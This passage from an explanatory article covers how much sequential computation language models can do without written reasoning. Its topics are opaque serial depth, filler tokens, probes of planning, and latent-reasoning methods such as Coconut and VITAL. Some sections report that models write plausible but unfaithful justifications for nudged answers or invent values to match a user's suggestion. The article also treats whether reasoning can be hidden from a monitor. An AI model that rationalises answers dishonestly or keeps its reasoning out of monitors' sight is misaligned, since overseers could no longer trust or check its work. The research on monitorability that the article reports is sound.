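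| Multiply by 3 | 27 | layers 5 and 6 | third pass |
| Add 4 | 31 | no layers left | fourth pass |

Within a pass, information can only move up through the layers. When the model writes "14", the result becomes an input token at the bottom of the network, and the next pass can use all six layers to process it. Writing therefore gives the model more sequential steps as well as a record of its results.

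Some chains have shortcuts. The first two instructions amount to 2x − 5, and the last two to 3y + 4. Applying the second formula to the result of the first gives 6x − 11, which is 31 when x is 7. A network could work out both formulas at the same time, combine them, and then substitute 7 for x, which takes three rounds instead of four. For 1,000 instructions of this kind, combining them in pairs would take about 11 rounds, if the network could handle the large numbers involved.

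According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), widely believed conjectures imply that some problems require many sequential steps, no matter how much work is done in parallel. One such problem is a standard form of planning in which actions have uncertain results.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind also calculated how long a chain of computation can fit between one readable token and the next, a length they call the **opaque serial depth**. They measure it in elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, counting operations that can happen at the same time as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a network can add four pairs, then two pairs, then the last two results.

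For Gemma 3 27B, they found this upper limit for a text of T tokens:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the limit is 11,662 sequential steps. Doubling the length of the text greatly increases the total arithmetic but adds only 20 steps, which supports the core of the fixed-computation objection. The limit doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the network either. The 27-billion-parameter model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest Gemma 3, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high.

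These are limits on elementary operations, and one step of human reasoning may require hundreds of them. A trained network may also use only a small part of the available depth. But a hundred tokens of written reasoning raise the limit to a chain of over a million operations.

Opaque serial depth depends on which parts of a computation count as readable, and "readable" has no precise definition. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way for developers to decide which parts count before training begins, based on the system's architecture, training recipe and planned use.

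### Benchmarks with writing allowed

Kambhampati and colleagues had found that prompting models to write out their steps barely improved their planning. Training models to do so helped much more. Later in 2024, the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on PlanBench. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The gap suggests that familiar names still helped, but the model could hardly have solved over 300 disguised puzzles just by retrieving known plans.

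Models have since improved much further. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Playing a game takes many actions, so the second score shows what a model can do over many passes. The claim that language models can't plan by themselves no longer fits these results, but the narrower claim that a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation is still correct.

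### Mathematics without written working

Researchers measure what models can do without written reasoning by making them answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested Claude Opus 4.5 this way on relatively easy competition math problems, which it got right 45% of the time. When the prompt also contained meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers counting up from 1, accuracy rose to 51%. If filler had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in ten million. Repeating the problem several times in the prompt raised accuracy by a similar amount.

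The filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the network more positions to work in. The network can compute something different at each position, perhaps testing one possible case, and the last position can collect the results through attention. But filler doesn't lengthen the chain of sequential steps, because its tokens are fixed in advance and can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. The improvement must come from doing more work in parallel or from making better use of the existing layers.

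This ability seems to be recent. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. It also showed that small transformers could learn to use filler in place of written reasoning on certain artificial tasks, so the older models' failure did not reflect a basic limit of the architecture.

Questions that require several facts in a row test more directly how many dependent steps a model can do in a single pass. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Danube begins, a model has to identify Germany before it can look up Berlin. If it can't write "Germany", the second lookup has to happen in a higher layer than the first. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* found that filler greatly improved the most capable models' answers to such questions.

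According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested models on math problems without letting them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it.

The time a student needs to solve a problem is a poor measure of how many steps must happen in sequence. A model may know a theorem that shortens the solution, or it may try several approaches at once. On path-star graphs, which offer fewer such shortcuts, *The Depth Ceiling* found that GPT-5.4 could look only seven nodes ahead without writing out its reasoning.

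Some very simple tasks also remain difficult. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* includes a task called Parity, which asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B performed close to chance. A network could solve this by combining the digits in pairs, which takes six rounds for 64 digits. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so, as with GPT-4's sum, it fails at a task its depth should allow.

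### How far ahead written reasoning looks

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* mainly examined what can be read from a model's hidden states while it writes its reasoning. The researchers tested two models on 12 tasks, from counting digits to competition math and general knowledge. One was Qwen3-32B, and the other was an older Qwen model with seven billion weights, which they trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. The older model's reasoning was much shorter and steadier, so they expected it to show as much planning as could be found on these tasks.

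The probes' targets at each token of the reasoning were the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. To predict tokens, a small added network transformed the hidden state and passed it through the model's own output layer, so a probe could predict any token in the vocabulary.

In the Parity task, the models wrote out their count digit by digit. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Immediately after the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so computing even one digit ahead of the written count would already have given the answer. In a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer likewise became readable only after the model had written out a complete path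 or loop.

Little in their training pushed these models to plan further ahead. They could always write the next step and continue from there, and they were rewarded for reaching the right answer regardless of how early they had computed it.

Probes for upcoming tokens also lost accuracy quickly with distance. In the smaller model, the true token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for each of the next two positions, but less often after that. The probes were accurate further ahead only in tasks with a very regular form, such as counting.

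Early hidden states rarely predicted the length of the reasoning, except in the two tasks where it can be inferred from the length of the question. This seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues, who could predict the length of ordinary answers from the end of the prompt. But they used greedy decoding, so each prompt had only one possible answer. A reasoning model may make a false start or check its work twice depending on which tokens it happens to sample, so the length isn't fully determined when the reasoning begins.

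### Answers that come before the reasoning

On easier questions, the probes can often read the answer much earlier. In tests of common sense and general knowledge, their accuracy rose sharply within the first few tokens of reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* cites several earlier studies that found similar signs, and suggests that these signs come from a rough first impression. In Qwen3-32B, the early probes were less accurate on almost all tasks than the model's answers without reasoning, and far less accurate than its answers after reasoning.

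Early predictions are still accurate enough to save some computation. When a probe predicted the answer with high confidence within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer directly. This skipped the reasoning for 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions, but never for Parity. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

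A model may also settle on an answer for a bad reason and then write an argument for it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with hidden nudges toward a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models often chose (A) for the new question too, and wrote plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, these nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

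"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the Anthropic paper that examined the carrot couplet, traces this process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned having worked out 4 by hand. Haiku could not calculate the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the multiplication still to come. This resembles backward planning, except that the goal was already in the prompt.

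Both findings can hold for the same model. If an answer takes more steps than a single pass can provide, the model can't settle on the correct one before it writes, as in Parity. But it can settle on a guess, or on an answer someone has suggested, and the written reasoning may then only support that answer. This also affects how far people can trust written reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments with tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. The models struggled to do these tasks without revealing to a monitor what they were doing.

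### Thinking of a number

Researchers use probes to look for a plan inside the network. A simpler approach is to ask a model to commit to a number without writing it down, then test whether it has. A program can rebuild the key-value cache from the text, so any number the model commits to must be determined by the conversation so far.

This makes a fair test possible:

1. Ask the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and to reply only that it is ready.
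2. Make ten copies of the conversation.
3. Ask "Is it 1?" in the first copy, "Is it 2?" in the second, and so on.
4. Count how often the model says yes.

A model that has chosen a number should say yes in exactly one copy, and in the same copy whenever someone repeats the test. A model that hasn't chosen one might instead say yes with a probability of 10% in each copy, as often as an honest player would on a first guess. It would average one yes per test, but only 39% of tests would contain exactly one yes, and in 35% it would say no to all ten numbers.

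Even a perfect score would not show that the model chose the number before it said it was ready. It might work out the number afresh in each copy and arrive at 7 every time. An experimenter could use activation patching to rule this out. A slightly different request might lead the model to choose 3. The experimenter could then take the hidden states at "ready" in that conversation and insert them into the first one. If the model now said yes to 3 instead of 7, the number would have been stored in those hidden states, much as Claude stored "rabbit" at the line break.

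Hangman allows a more gradual test. Suppose the model announces a five-letter word, the player guesses A, and the model replies that A is the third letter, which fits "crane", "plate" and "brand". The model can play a convincing game without ever choosing a word, as long as every reply leaves at least one word possible. To check for this, an experimenter can make copies of the game after each turn and ask the model in each copy to reveal its word. If the model chose "crane" at the start, it should name "crane" in nearly all the copies, from the first turn on. If it names twenty different words in the early copies but the same word in the late ones, it settled on that word during the game, as the guesses and replies ruled out the alternatives.

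The result can also fall between these two extremes, with the model favoring one word without excluding others. For example, when Claude planned a rhyme, it favored "rabbit" but kept "habit" as a candidate.

A reasoning model can avoid the problem by writing the word in reasoning that the player doesn't see. The secret is then real, and the word can differ from game to game because the model samples it. But if the program deletes earlier reasoning before the next turn, as some programs do, the model no longer has access to the word.

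### Feeding back vectors instead of tokens

**Latent reasoning** models such as Coconut continue their reasoning without writing it, by feeding the final hidden state back in place of a token. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, describe the two kinds of step. Write h for the hidden state at the last position and e(y) for the vector that normally represents token y at the bottom of the network:

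- written step: next input = e(y), where y is the token the model has just chosen
- latent step: next input = h

A latent step can pass on much more detail than a single token, and it returns a result from the top of the network to the bottom. The fixed number of layers therefore no longer limits unwritten reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the longest possible chain of such reasoning grows in proportion to the number of latent steps, so eight steps allow a chain roughly eight times as long. If a model could also store the vectors from these steps between conversations and keep working on them, neither the number of layers nor the length of the text would limit the chain.

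Ordinary models can't use their own hidden states as input without being trained to. Coconut, an early design, starts from written solutions and gradually replaces the written steps with latent ones. CODI and CoLaR learn to compress written reasoning into vectors. During training, SIM-CoT adds a second network that checks whether each latent step matches a step of the solution.

Zhou and colleagues built a hybrid called VITAL. A separate program marks the most important fifth of the tokens in each step of a written solution. VITAL learns to write those tokens and replaces each stretch between them with one latent step. A small added network decides at every step whether to write a token or take a latent step. The researchers trained all these designs on school math problems and tested them on four sets of similar problems. The table shows average accuracy, with the average number of tokens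 and latent steps combined in brackets.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| All reasoning written | 45.2% (25.9) | 52.8% (24.3) |
| Coconut | 38.4% (8.0) | 36.8% (8.0) |
| CODI | 25.4% (8.0) | 46.1% (8.0) |
| CoLaR | 35.9% (11.2) | 46.7% (10.1) |
| SIM-CoT | 38.7% (12.0) | 44.3% (12.0) |
| VITAL, with reinforcement learning | 42.4% (9.4) | 49.1% (9.1) |

Written reasoning was the most accurate in both models, although it took more than twice as many steps. VITAL, which still wrote down part of its work, came closest. Numbers made up a much larger share of what it wrote than they do in ordinary written reasoning. Accuracy also depended on which tokens VITAL wrote. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, it scored 65.4% when it wrote the most important tokens and 62.1% when it wrote the least important ones, almost the same as Coconut's 62.0%. The model scored 71.3% when it wrote out all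 its reasoning.

One reason may be that writing removes small errors. If a hidden state represents a number with a slight error but is still closest to 27, choosing the token "27" makes the number exact again. A latent step passes the error on to the next calculation, where it can grow. To test this, Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states during reasoning, and Coconut lost more accuracy than VITAL.

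On harder problems, VITAL with Qwen3-1.7B averaged 50.8% across three sets of math problems and one of science questions, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning, and used less than a third as many steps. It led only on the science questions, while written reasoning was slightly or clearly ahead on all three math sets. VITAL had also received reinforcement learning, which the written version had not. Without it, VITAL scored 41.6%.

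Another method, Soft Thinking, needs no extra training. It feeds the network a mixture of token vectors, each weighted by its token's probability. In the weather example, the next input would be 0.665 times the vector for "sunny", plus 0.245 times the vector for "cold", plus 0.090 times the vector for "Tuesday". This avoids choosing a single word at that step and keeps the input closer to the kind used in training.

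Zhou and colleagues tested small models, with at most about three billion weights, mostly on school math. Their results don't show how well latent reasoning would work in a model the size of GPT-6 Astra. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat latent steps as opaque in their calculations, but they note that methods for translating hidden states into words might make some steps understandable.
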